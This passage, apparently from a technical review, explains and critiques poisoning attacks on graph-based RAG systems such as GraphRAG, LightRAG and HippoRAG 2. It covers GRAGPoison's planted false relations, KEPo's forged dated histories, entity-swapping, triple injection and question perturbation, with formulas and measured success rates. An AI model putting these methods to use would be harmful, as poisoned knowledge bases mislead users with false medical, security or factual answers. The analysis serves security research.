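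Their second explanation is that the language model reconciles contradictions while it builds the index. They say that when a passage contains both the true claim and the false one, the model tends to write an accurate description. This is their interpretation, and no experiment tests it separately. It also requires the model to process both claims together. A planted document is usually separate from the genuine one, so this often happens only later, when the model condenses all the descriptions of one entity. Even then, the model has to choose between the claims, perhaps using what it learned in training or the number of documents supporting each. Training doesn't help with a fact that appears only in a company's private files, and the attacker may have planted more documents than the company has.

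Chen and colleagues add that planted facts often have few links to the rest of the graph and form small communities that rank low. This fits the very low success rate in GraphRAG's global search, where a few planted sentences have to influence the summary of a whole community. Among the graph systems, the attack succeeded most often against HippoRAG 2, which keeps passages in its graph. This result is consistent with the idea that rewriting text into entities and relations weakens the poison, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

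### A new entity with one edge

The remaining explanation concerns ranking. Suppose someone asks how to mitigate Stuxnet, a piece of malware. One genuine document states that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running malicious code inside another program. Another states that a measure called Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates DLL injection. The attacker plants the claim that user training mitigates Stuxnet. Liang and colleagues use this example, but the edge counts below are invented. DLL Injection is an established entity with twelve edges, and User Training is a new entity with one.

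| Relation | Degrees of the two entities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet – DLL Injection | 3 + 12 | 15 |
| DLL Injection – Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | 12 + 2 | 14 |
| Stuxnet – Windows | 3 + 8 | 11 |
| Stuxnet – User Training (planted) | 3 + 1 | 4 |

If the retriever picks all five entities and the prompt has room for three relations, the planted relation is left out. Planting the same claim five times does not help, because the copies merge into one edge with a weight of 5 and User Training still has a degree of 1. In plain RAG, those five copies could fill the top five results.

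But this protection is easy to lose. GraphRAG ranks relations between two retrieved entities above relations that involve only one, and considers degree only after that. The question names Stuxnet but not DLL Injection, while the description of User Training mentions mitigating Stuxnet and may match the question closely. If the retriever returns Stuxnet and User Training but not DLL Injection, the planted relation ranks first, even though its total is 4 and the genuine one's is 15.

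The attacker can also choose a wrong answer that the graph already contains. If User Training had nine genuine edges, the planted edge would be its tenth. The planted relation's total would then be 13, enough to displace the relation between Stuxnet and Windows.

Liang and colleagues did not rerun PoisonedRAG with the degree ranking switched off, so they have not shown how much of the drop the ranking causes. The nearest evidence again comes from GRAGPoison, where adding three supporting relations to each false one raised the new entity's degree and improved the attack's success rate by 40% to 60%. This suggests that connections matter a great deal, but each supporting relation also gives the generator another false statement to read, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

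## False relations and forged histories in graphs built from text

Planting the same false claim five times does little in a knowledge graph, because the copies merge into one edge. But a graph gives the attacker an opportunity that a plain collection of passages does not, because the answers to many different questions may depend on the same relation, and one false relation can make them all wrong. GRAGPoison, an attack on graph-based RAG designed by Liang and colleagues, looks for these shared relations and plants a competing false relation for each one.

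### Choosing which relations to poison

The answers to two questions about the malware Stuxnet, how to mitigate it and how to detect it, may both depend on the fact that Stuxnet uses DLL injection. PoisonedRAG would need separate passages for each question, while GRAGPoison can attack both by replacing that shared fact.

The attacker has a list of target questions but cannot see the graph, and so has to infer which relations the system will use to answer each question. Choosing among those relations is then a case of set cover, a standard problem in computer science. If Q is the set of target questions and C(r) is the set of questions that depend on relation r, the attacker wants the smallest set of relations R for which

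∪ C(r) = Q, taken over all r in R.

Every target question must depend on at least one relation in R. No known method quickly finds the smallest such set for every long list of questions, so Liang and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. In each round, it picks the relation that covers the most uncovered questions, and it stops when every question is covered.

Suppose there are five target questions. Relation A covers questions 1, 2 and 3, relation B covers 3 and 4, and relation C covers only 5.

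| Round | New questions covered by A | By B | By C | Choice | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 1 | B | 5 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | C | None |

B's count falls from 2 to 1 after the first round because A already covers question 3. B and C then tie, and the attacker can pick either. Covering all five questions takes three relations. No smaller set would work, since only B covers question 4 and only C covers question 5. An attacker who can add only two false relations could stop after the second round and still reach four of the five.

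The greedy choice does not always give the smallest set, but if no relation covers more than n questions, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum size. When n is 3, this limit is about 1.8 times the minimum.

This saves more planted text when the questions overlap more. If each question depends on a different relation, the attacker needs one false relation per question. Liang and colleagues made their test questions from random paths through a single graph. Many of those paths probably pass through the same well-connected entities, so the questions may overlap more than a real attacker's would.

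### A different route from Stuxnet

To poison the triple "Stuxnet, uses, DLL injection", the attacker keeps the subject and relation type but changes the object. The planted triple might be "Stuxnet, uses, process hollowing". Process hollowing, like DLL injection, runs malicious code inside a legitimate program.

This false relation sends the generator to a different part of the graph instead of stating the wrong answer directly. The information there about how to mitigate process hollowing may be accurate. The final answer is wrong only if the two techniques call for different measures, so the attacker has to choose the substitute with some care.

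The true relation is still in the graph, so the planted text claims that Stuxnet recently switched techniques. The two relations can then both be true, one of the past and one of the present, and a language model summarizing the descriptions of Stuxnet has no contradiction to resolve. CorruptRAG's claim that other sources are outdated works in much the same way.

The attacker also plants supporting relations, which link the substitute to other entities and so raise its degree. In the earlier example with invented edge counts, Stuxnet had 3 edges and DLL injection had 12, which gave the genuine relation a total of 15. A substitute that is new to the graph has only one edge, for a total of 4, and three supporting relations would raise the total to 7. But if the substitute, process hollowing, already had eight genuine edges, the false relation and its three supports would bring it to 12, and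 the planted relation's total would also be 15. Supporting relations may therefore work best when the attacker picks an entity that already has many edges in the graph.

### How well GRAGPoison worked

When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, GRAGPoison's success rates on questions in the four datasets were, from lowest to highest, 75.8%, 76.1%, 89.2% and 96.4%. The average was 84%, compared with 61% for PoisonedRAG against the same system. GRAGPoison's lowest rate was above PoisonedRAG's highest, 68.4%.

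Liang and colleagues then tested the attack with parts removed. Leaving out the claim that the change was recent lowered the success rate by 18.3 points on average. The supporting relations mattered much more, adding 40 to 60 points. If those tests started from the rates above, a false relation without support succeeded on at most 56% of the questions in any dataset, which is below PoisonedRAG's lowest rate of 57.6%. Even with a well-chosen false relation, the attack would therefore need the supporting relations to outperform PoisonedRAG.

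GRAGPoison uses less poisoning text than PoisonedRAG, but the saving is smaller than the 68% claimed in the study's introduction. With GPT-4o as the writer, the largest saving was on the geography questions, where GRAGPoison used 104.7 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG used 154.2. That is about 68% as much text, or 32% less.

PoisonedRAG's baseline figures are also uncertain, because they are identical in the test that counts any wrong answer and in the targeted test, which counts only the answer the attacker chose. This does not affect GRAGPoison's own rates, but it makes the size of its lead over PoisonedRAG uncertain in at least one of the two tests. If PoisonedRAG's figures count any wrong answer, they overstate its targeted success, and GRAGPoison's lead in the targeted test is larger than reported. If they count only the chosen answer, the first test scores PoisonedRAG more strictly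 than GRAGPoison, and the 23-point average lead is partly an effect of the scoring.

### Giving the false fact a past

GRAGPoison plants claims that something has changed. Chen and colleagues argue that a bare false claim fails in a graph because it contradicts what is already there and connects to very little of it. Their attack, KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), presented at the WWW conference in 2026, adds a history of the change by inventing a series of dated steps that lead from the true fact to the false one.

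The attacker first asks the target system the question and records its answer, which supplies the true fact and often a date. If there is no date, a language model suggests one. The model then writes the rest of the history:

- A false fact of about 40 words, with a later date, credits a new report and rejects the true answer.
- A bridge of 20 to 30 words accepts the true answer as the earlier understanding but describes it as incomplete or out of date.
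- An opening of 15 to 25 words describes an even earlier stage and mentions neither answer.
- A second bridge connects that opening to the true fact.

Arranged by date, the planted text is

d = f₀ ⊕ L₁ ⊕ f₁ ⊕ L₂ ⊕ f₂,

where f₀ is the invented early stage, f₁ the true fact, f₂ the false one, and L₁ and L₂ the bridges between them.

One of their examples is about diagnosing and following up rectal cancer. The genuine guidelines recommend MRI, colonoscopy and several other tests. The planted text begins with imaging research from the early 2000s, then describes MRI and colonoscopy as standard practice but claims that recent studies have found limitations. It ends with an invented 2024 report favoring PET scans and genetic profiling, with stool DNA tests for follow-up. Each entity that appears in both the guidelines and the planted text is a possible link between the planted facts and the existing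 graph.

KEPo's attacker cannot see the documents, the graph or any model's parameters, but must be able to ask the system questions. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG does not need this access, which is easy to get for a public search assistant but harder for an internal company tool, where the attacker would need an account. The published instructions for the writing model describe the answer it is given as correct, so it is unclear whether the experiments always used the target system's own reply or sometimes took the answer from the dataset. This would matter when the clean system gets a question wrong, because a forged history built from its reply would start from a mistake.

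### Conditional perplexity

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for writing the history. They measure how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|).

This is conditional perplexity. Here p(Y | X) is the probability that the model would continue X with exactly Y, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A value of 1 means the model gave every token in Y a probability of 1. A value of 20 means its average uncertainty per token was equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

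They want to show that the false fact together with its bridge has a lower conditional perplexity than the false fact alone, given the true fact. If the bridge L₂ has l₀ tokens and the false fact f₂ has l₁, then

C-PPL(L₂, f₂ | f₁) = [p(L₂ | f₁) · p(f₂ | L₂, f₁)]^(−1/(l₀ + l₁)).

They assume that, after the bridge, the false fact is almost certain to come next, so that p(f₂ | L₂, f₁) is close to 1. They also assume that l₀ and l₁ are about equal, and that the bridge is more probable than the false fact would be without it, or p(L₂ | f₁) > p(f₂ | f₁). It follows that

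C-PPL(L₂, f₂ | f₁) ≈ p(L₂ | f₁)^(−1/(2l₁)) < p(f₂ | f₁)^(−1/(2l₁)) < p(f₂ | f₁)^(−1/l₁),

and the last expression is the conditional perplexity of the false fact alone. They extend the same reasoning to the invented early stage and its bridge, and conclude that the complete text has a lower value still.

The first assumption can't be right, because a language model can't predict the exact wording of a 40-word passage, even if a bridge makes it obvious that some revision is coming. Even if the model gave each of the passage's roughly 50 tokens a 90% chance, the probability of the whole passage would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

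The conclusion can hold without assuming that the false fact is certain once the bridge is given. When the bridge and the false fact are equally long, their joint perplexity is the geometric mean of their separate values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the false fact alone has a conditional perplexity of 40, the bridge has 30, and the false fact after the bridge has 20. The joint value is √(30 × 20), or about 24, which is well below 40. Treating the false fact as certain would give √30, or about 5. The direction of the inequality is therefore plausible, but assuming certainty greatly exaggerates the benefit.

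The assumption of equal lengths does not match the writing model's instructions, under which the bridge should be 20 to 30 words and the false fact about 40. The mismatch does not invalidate the inequality, but it makes the third assumption less informative. A shorter text usually has a higher total probability because it has fewer tokens, so the bridge could be more probable than the false fact without being more coherent.

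A deeper problem is that perplexity is an average over the whole text. An attacker could lower it by repeating the true fact ten times before stating the false one, because a model easily predicts a sentence it has just read. This would lower perplexity without necessarily making the false claim more believable. KEPo's full text also includes the true fact, and part of the predicted reduction comes from counting those easy tokens. The probability of the false fact after the model has read the bridge is more important, but the argument assumes from the start that it is nearly 1.

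The graph systems in these experiments rank entities, relations and communities by measures such as similarity and number of connections. They don't calculate perplexity for this ranking, so lowering it doesn't necessarily move a text up the results. Perplexity might still affect whether a generator accepts the text after retrieval. Chen and colleagues report no measured values, so the connection between their formula and the attack's success is untested.

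### Taking the history apart

The experiments with the bridges removed are better evidence. The table shows success rates against LightRAG on questions about stories, with PoisonedRAG for comparison.

| Planted text | Global search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Complete KEPo text | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| No bridge from the early stage to the true fact | 38.7% | 45.4% |
| No bridge from the true fact to the false one | 33.2% | 46.5% |
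| Neither bridge | 29.3% | 36.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 28.8% | 36.8% |

Without the two bridges, KEPo performs almost exactly like PoisonedRAG. In local search, removing the early-stage bridge surprisingly weakens the attack slightly more than removing the one that leads directly to the false fact. This suggests that the account of how the true answer came about does more than give the generator a reason to reject that answer.

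But removing a bridge also makes the text shorter. In a separate test on GraphRAG, KEPo's success rate was low for texts under 60 words, rose quickly with length and levelled off only after about 100 words. Some of the loss in the table may therefore come from the text being shorter and containing fewer entities for the graph to connect. A fairer test would replace each bridge with an equally long passage about the same entities that describes no change over time.

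The results on stories give another reason to doubt that the forged history has to be believable. Those questions are about fiction written before the twentieth century, whose plots a recent report cannot change. But KEPo succeeded on 70.3% of them with GraphRAG's local search, compared with 63.2% of the medical questions, where guidelines do change. The forged updates seem to have worked on the generators whether or not the subject could change.

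### KEPo against the other attacks

The next table gives the average success rate across the stories, the medical texts and MuSiQue. GPT-4o judged the responses and counted one as a success only if it supported the attacker's answer without contradicting it elsewhere.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
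| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

KEPo has the highest average on every graph system, 7.5 to 18 points above the next best attack. On plain RAG, the four attacks are practically tied. When the comparison includes only questions that each system answered correctly before the attack, most of the rates fall, but KEPo still leads on all five graph configurations.

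CorruptRAG's results are the surprise. Its authors designed it for plain RAG, yet in this comparison it matched or beat GRAGPoison on every graph configuration. One explanation is that both attacks present the falsehood as newer information, and this matters more than any careful use of the graph. Another is that the set-up put GRAGPoison at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description, and they gave it one planted text per target, as they did KEPo and CorruptRAG. GRAGPoison in its original form spreads several texts about each false relation through the corpus and depends on questions that share relations. (PoisonedRAG had five texts per target, so a shortage of text does not explain its low rates.)

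Success also depends heavily on the kind of question. On MuSiQue, whose questions join short facts, GRAGPoison succeeded on 80.2% of questions with GraphRAG's local search and KEPo on 83.2%. With LightRAG's local search, GRAGPoison was slightly ahead, at 76.3% to 75.1%. These rates are consistent with those Liang and colleagues reported for their own attack. On the medical texts, GRAGPoison reached only 28.7% with GraphRAG's local search, against KEPo's 63.2%. A question about the main methods of diagnosing a cancer needs a list or an explanation, and one altered relation will rarely change all of it, whereas KEPo's text states a complete alternative answer.

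There is no good evidence that KEPo is generally better at poisoning multi-hop questions, although it seems better suited to questions with longer answers. GRAGPoison's advantage over attacks on text is also unsettled. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) found that a version of GRAGPoison did worse than PoisonedRAG-style text poisoning.

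The GraphRAG rows show results for Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of Microsoft's system that Chen and colleagues used to save money. In global search, Nano-GraphRAG ranks the communities and keeps only the top few, so a small poisoned community ranked below those never reaches the language model. In Microsoft's version, it might reach the model, which might or might not give the resulting draft a low score. Chen and colleagues expect the two versions to perform similarly on small datasets, but they did not run the attacks on Microsoft's.

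KEPo does not need an expensive model to write its texts. When the much smaller Qwen3-14B replaced GPT-4o, the success rate in LightRAG's local search fell by only two to three points on each dataset. In global search it fell by about eight or nine points on the stories and medical texts. Success in local search also varied little with the generator, the model that answers the questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1-8B, it stayed between 62.9% and 64.0% on the stories and between 56.9% and 60.0% on the medical texts. All four models are now well behind the leading ones, and DenialRAG's results on newer generators were uneven, so KEPo's rates may not hold on current models.

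### Where the planted text ranks

Chen and colleagues attribute KEPo's success partly to the planted material ranking high among the retrieved results, but their measurements give this only limited support. On the medical texts with LightRAG, planted material ranked first for about 5% of questions in both search modes, and in the top ten for 69.1% in local search and 78.2% in global search.

The attack still succeeded on 57.4% of those questions in local search. If success required the planted text to reach the top ten, KEPo worked about 83% of the time once the text was there, usually with genuine material ranked above it. The same calculation gives 54% for global search, even though the planted text reached the top ten more often. KEPo's weaker performance against LightRAG in global search therefore does not come from a failure to retrieve the planted text. The generator may be harder to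 mislead when its input includes broad information about the subject, or it may combine the true and false answers in a way that the judge did not count as a success.

This makes the planted text's claims matter more than its rank. It also suggests that an operator could not rely on outranking KEPo's text with more genuine material, because the forged history can lead the generator to treat the higher-ranked material as outdated.

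### Linking several poisoned facts

When the attacker has many related targets, KEPo can also join the poisoned groups to try to form a larger false community that ranks higher and whose members support one another.

The attacker compares the embeddings of the false answers and selects the k most similar pairs. Texts connected through these pairs, directly or through other texts, form a group. For each text, the attacker extracts a small graph and finds its most connected entity, using degree centrality,

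C(v) = deg(v) / (N − 1),

where deg(v) is the degree of entity v and N is the number of entities in that small graph. A language model then invents relations between the central entities of the texts in each group. Two false claims about cancer treatment, for example, might end up connected through an invented relation between the treatments they recommend.

Unlike GRAGPoison, which uses little text, KEPo writes a full history for each question and then adds more text to connect the histories.

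The extra work of linking texts achieves little, raising the average success rate by between 0.9 and 1.8 points on the graph systems. The rate also rose by 1.0 point on plain RAG, which has no graph or communities, so even this small gain may have little to do with building a larger community. On GraphRAG, the benefit grew more slowly after five linked texts, and the success rate dipped slightly at eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the texts become less similar as the group grows, and that forced connections between unrelated subjects make the poison less coherent.

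## Attacks that break or rewrite the graph's structure

GRAGPoison and KEPo add text to the corpus and rely on the indexing model to turn it into false relations. An attacker can also alter existing data, such as the wording of a source document, the triples in a knowledge graph or the files that hold the finished index. The access required ranges from an ordinary wiki account to write access to the operator's database, and the attacks that need the most access are not always the most damaging.

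### Rewriting three passages to control one answer

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, assume an attacker who can edit a small part of a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia article, but cannot add documents or see the graph. In the Targeted Knowledge Poisoning Attack (TKPA), the attacker tries to change the answer to one question while rewriting as little text as possible. The hard part is predicting which passages will matter once the software turns the text into a graph.

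The attacker first looks for the community where a small edit will have the most effect. For an entity named in the question, each community that contains it gets the score

V = (1 + D)(1 + B) / log(1 + T).

D is the number of edges the entity has inside the community, and T is the length of the community's summary. B is the entity's betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest path between two other entities runs through it. The score is high when the entity is well connected and the summary is short, because a changed fact then makes up more of what the generator reads.

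The attacker keeps only the passages about this entity and its direct neighbours, and ranks them by

C = 0.5 · S_graph + 0.3 · S_question + 0.2 · S_tone.

S_graph measures how central the passage's entity is in this small neighbourhood, S_question measures how similar the passage is to the question, and S_tone measures how emotive the passage's language is. A language model then rewrites the top passages, changing their facts or tone but keeping their style.

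The attacker needs a graph to use these formulas, but supposedly cannot see the operator's. Wen and colleagues do not explain how the attacker would get one, but an attacker could run the same software on the same public text to build a similar graph. This is less reliable if the operator's corpus also contains thousands of other documents, because they would change the graph's communities.

The tests used *The Little Prince* and the Wikipedia articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble. A language model judged whether each answer was the poisoned one. TKPA succeeded on 93.1%, 89.5% and 91.2% of the questions, compared with 71.5%, 68.9% and 70.8% for PoisonedRAG. Its success rate was 55.8% with one passage rewritten, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three, and further edits added little.

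Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes a document's score by three to five percentage points. TKPA's lead over PoisonedRAG is large enough to be meaningful even with so few questions. But the weights in the ranking formula gained only 1.4 points over equal weights, which is about one question across all three documents combined. The 48-word edit that Wen and colleagues emphasise was the smallest for any question, while the average was 155 words for *The Little Prince* and more than 320 for each of the Wikipedia articles.

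### Making references vague

Their other attack, UKPA (Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack), is meant to make the system worse at answering questions in general. To build a useful graph, the indexing model has to recognize when a name, a description and a pronoun refer to the same entity. An invented example is "The pilot drew a sheep. He gave it to the prince." If an attacker changes "He" to "Someone", the sentence is still grammatical, but it no longer gives the model a basis for connecting the pilot with the prince.

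For each passage, the attacker has a language model list which expressions refer to which entities and propose small rewrites that loosen those links. The attacker then extracts entities and relations from the passage before and after each rewrite, and picks the rewrite with the highest score:

I = 0.25 · S_entity + 0.25 · S_relation + 0.5 · (1 − S_vec).

S_entity and S_relation measure how many entities and relations appear in one version but not the other, and S_vec is the similarity between the embeddings of the two versions. As printed, the score favours rewrites that move away from the original meaning, because 1 − S_vec grows as the two versions diverge. Wen and colleagues say it favours rewrites that stay close to that meaning. Only the separate limits on each rewrite, such as the limit on its size, keep rewrites close to the original.

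Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both. All of these figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be on a test of 20 questions. Even on a test that small, a drop from 19 correct answers to 10 would be too large to put down to chance.

The attacker changed 32 words of *The Little Prince* and 60 words of the article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. Wen and colleagues report these edits as 0.033% and 0.045% of the text, but these percentages are probably too low. Their word count for *The Little Prince* is 94,496, but the book has only about 17,000 words in English, and 94,496 is close to its length in characters. With the lower word count, the edits would still be only about 0.2% of the book.

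To show that the graph itself had changed, they compared its edges before and after the attack using Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. LightRAG's graph of the war article had 388 edges before the attack and 378 after it, and the reported figures imply that 56 appeared in both. The similarity is therefore 56 / (388 + 378 − 56), or 0.0789. In the other three tests, it was between 0.14 and 0.21.

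Some of this apparently large difference may have nothing to do with the attack, because a language model may well extract somewhat different relations each time it processes the same passage. Wen and colleagues did not build a second graph from the unaltered text to measure this variation. The node counts also fit the proposed mechanism badly. If mentions of one entity had split into several nodes, the graphs should have gained nodes, but all four lost some, with LightRAG's graph of *The Little Prince* falling from 163 to 131. Perhaps the model dropped vague references instead of creating new entities for them. The loss of accuracy is better evidence than the change in the graph that the attack works.

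Both attacks require only the ability to edit, which makes them among the more realistic ones in this section. A vague pronoun looks like bad style, so it may stay on a wiki longer than a false date would, although another editor could fix it without suspecting an attack. But each index in these tests appears to have covered a single document, whereas a larger corpus would often include a second source for the facts that the attacker had altered or obscured.

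### Swapping names throughout a corpus

In *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026), the attacker swaps mentions of people, organisations, dates and other entities across the whole corpus instead of writing false claims. The attacker doesn't need to see the graph.

The attacker picks the names in two ways. Software finds all the named entities in the corpus and selects the 5% that appear in the most documents, separately for each type of entity. A language model also reasons through each target question and lists the entities needed to answer it, and the attacker keeps those that appear in the corpus. The attacker then puts all the selected names of one type in a list e₁, e₂, …, e_m and replaces each with the one before it:

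π(e_i) = e_{i−1}, and π(e₁) = e_m.

If the list is Obama, Trump, Biden, every "Obama" becomes "Biden", every "Trump" becomes "Obama" and every "Biden" becomes "Trump". The sentences remain grammatical because people's names replace other people's names and dates replace other dates.

Xiao and colleagues describe this as an attack on the graph's topology, meaning its pattern of connections, which cuts the chains of facts needed to answer multi-hop questions such as who is married to the director of Film A. But a swap made consistently everywhere only renames the nodes and leaves that pattern unchanged.

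| Names swapped everywhere | What the corpus then says | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smith directed Film A and is married to Jones | Jones |
| Smith and Brown | Brown directed Film A and is married to Jones | Jones |
| Jones and Lee | Smith directed Film A and is married to Lee | Lee |
| Film A and Film B | Smith directed Film B, and Brown, who is married to Lee, directed Film A | Lee |

Renaming the director, who links the two facts, does not change the answer. It changes only when the swap affects the answer itself or the entity named in the question. In practice, some connections probably break because the software will miss nicknames, pronouns and unusual spellings. Still, much of the attack's effect must come from attaching true facts to the wrong names.

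The results are consistent with this. The table shows success rates with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions from each dataset. 2WikiMultihopQA is another set of multi-hop questions, and GFM-RAG is another graph-based system.

| Dataset | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | GFM-RAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 90.0% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| MuSiQue | 99.2% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 90.2% |

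PoisonedRAG's success rates in the same 12 tests ranged from 57% to 75%. LogicPoison succeeded more often against plain RAG, which has no graph to corrupt, than against GraphRAG on every dataset, and the same was true with two other language models. These rates count an attack as successful if the correct answer does not appear word for word in the response. When a language model judged the response's meaning instead, GraphRAG usually did slightly worse than plain RAG. Neither measure suggests that the attack depends on a graph.

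The success rates also include the systems' ordinary mistakes. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a crude attack that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison succeeded 18.8% of the time against GraphRAG, so ordinary mistakes probably account for at most 18.8 of LogicPoison's 78.4 percentage points.

This attack requires changing the most common names wherever they appear, so the attacker must control the software that imports the documents or the supplier that provides them. Anyone who read the result would notice swapped presidents, but might miss swapped customer names or part numbers. An attacker with this much access could instead change only the facts behind the target answers, which would be harder to notice.

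### Adding triples to an existing graph

When a system answers from an existing knowledge graph, the attacker writes triples directly. The attacker in *RAG Safety* can read the graph and add triples, but cannot change or delete existing ones. The attacker cannot see the retriever, the generator or the system's responses, and does not know the right answer to the target question. Every planted triple has to use entities and relation types already in the graph, since new ones would be easier to spot.

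One example is the question of which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. An attacker plants a single triple connecting Manchester to England. The graph already records that England is part of the United Kingdom, so a chain of facts now leads from the film to the wrong country.

To build such chains automatically, the attacker asks GPT-4 for wrong but plausible answers to the question and matches five of them to entities in the graph. A smaller language model, trained on knowledge graphs, then predicts which relations a system would follow to find the answer. The attacker starts from the entity in the question, follows genuine triples for every step but the last, and plants

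(e_{n−1}, r_n, â).

Here e_{n−1} is the entity reached after n−1 steps, r_n is the last relation, and â is the wrong answer. Only the final link of the chain is false. If the graph has no genuine path, the attacker picks random entities as intermediate steps and plants those links too. The attacker can plant at most four triples for each wrong answer, or 20 for each question.

*RAG Safety* tests this on four systems and two sets of questions, WebQSP and the harder CWQ, both built on a large knowledge graph called Freebase. Many questions have several correct answers. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds. The last column shows how often the system's top answer was one of the attacker's five. G-Retriever has no CWQ figures because processing that dataset would have taken more than 100 hours.

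| System | Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Attacker's answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.3 | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| RoG | CWQ | 54.9 | 36.5 | 43.2% |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 66.9 | 50.2 | 18.9% |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 49.7 | 41.8 | 29.0% |
| GCR | WebQSP | 71.1 | 63.9 | 14.4% |
| GCR | CWQ | 52.3 | 46.9 | 19.1% |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 52.4 | 46.3 | 15.0% |

Planting 20 random triples instead never lowered F1 by more than about five points, so the misleading chains matter. But the attack often adds wrong answers without removing the right ones, so a user would see the right answer in a list with several wrong ones. On WebQSP, RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of the questions, down from 85.9%, while its precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%.

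The harm is also smaller than the last column suggests. SubgraphRAG ranked one of the attacker's answers first for 29.0% of the CWQ questions, but the share with a correct answer ranked first fell by only 7.6 points, from 53.9% to 46.3%. For most of those questions, the system's top answer would probably have been wrong without the attack.

### Why a retrieved triple often has no effect

The retrievers returned at least one planted triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions, but the attacker's answer was the top answer far less often. *RAG Safety* attributes the gap to the language models, which can reject a false triple that conflicts with what they learned in training. The systems' designs fit this explanation. RoG, the most vulnerable system, relies entirely on a model specially trained on knowledge graphs. GCR uses such a model only to propose answers and lets a general-purpose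 model choose among them, and its F1 fell by no more than about seven points. *RAG Safety* also finds that models that reason better over knowledge graphs are more easily misled by poisoned ones, presumably because they follow the retrieved chain more faithfully.

The 90% figure also comes from a lenient measure. The attacker plants up to 20 triples supporting five different answers, and retrieving any one of those triples counts as a success. The retrieved triple may be only part of a chain, and it still competes with the genuine triples, which remain in the graph.

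Outsiders can realistically add triples to a public graph such as Wikidata, but a company's curated medical database is much harder to reach. The tests also made retrieval easier than it might be in practice, because the attacker added triples to a small piece of Freebase prepared in advance for each question rather than to the whole graph. These pieces averaged about 4,200 triples.

### Editing questions and cutting links

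Two other studies assume much deeper access. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of access. At the first, the attacker can edit the user's question and see how the retrieved passages rank. At the second, the attacker can also use the retriever's gradients to choose the edits. At the third, the attacker can also delete triples from the small graph that the system assembles for that question.

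The system they attack retrieves ten passages, uses the triples from those passages as a starting point and follows the graph to find more evidence. If the right passages drop out of the top ten, the search begins in the wrong place. The attacker therefore replaces up to five words of the question, provided that its embedding stays similar enough to the original, and tries to minimise

L = (1/K) · Σ w_i · max(K − r_i + 1, 0).

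K is 10, the sum runs over the passages that the original question retrieved, and r_i is the new rank of passage i. A passage stops contributing once it falls out of the top ten. The weight w_i depends on the passage's original rank and roughly halves with each place down the ranking, so the passage originally ranked first carries about half of the total weight.

At the deepest level, the attacker deletes 5% of the triples in the question's graph, starting with bridging triples, which connect the main entities of different documents. The system needs these triples to get from one document's facts to another's.

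Tang and colleagues score answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the generator, average F1 over three datasets and three retrievers fell from 30.8 to 19.8 when the attacker had only the rankings, to 14.7 with gradients, and to 13.9 with deletions as well. A separate test on HotpotQA shows how much each part contributes. Supporting-fact F1 measures how well the system retrieved the evidence needed for the answer.

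| What the attacker changed | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8 | 38.3 |
| Triples only | 52.8 | 37.0 |
| Question only, with gradients | 28.6 | 33.5 |
| Question, with gradients, and triples | 27.4 | 31.8 |

The edits to the question cause nearly all the damage. Deleting triples lowers answer F1 by 3.0 points on its own, and by a further 1.2 points when the question is also edited. The deletions affect retrieval more when the question edits are milder. With edits based on rankings alone, supporting-fact F1 was 37.9, almost the same as with no attack, but adding the deletions lowered it to 31.3. Tang and colleagues suggest that retrieval can normally recover from a slightly worse starting point by following links in the graph to the missing evidence, and that deleting bridging triples prevents this.

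In the same figures, the milder edits lowered answer quality but barely changed retrieval, so something other than missing evidence must have caused much of the loss. The edited questions may have confused the generator, or they may have asked something different. Questions with similar embeddings can differ in meaning, since replacing one name or number can change the answer. If an edit changes the correct answer, the system is marked down for answering the edited question correctly.

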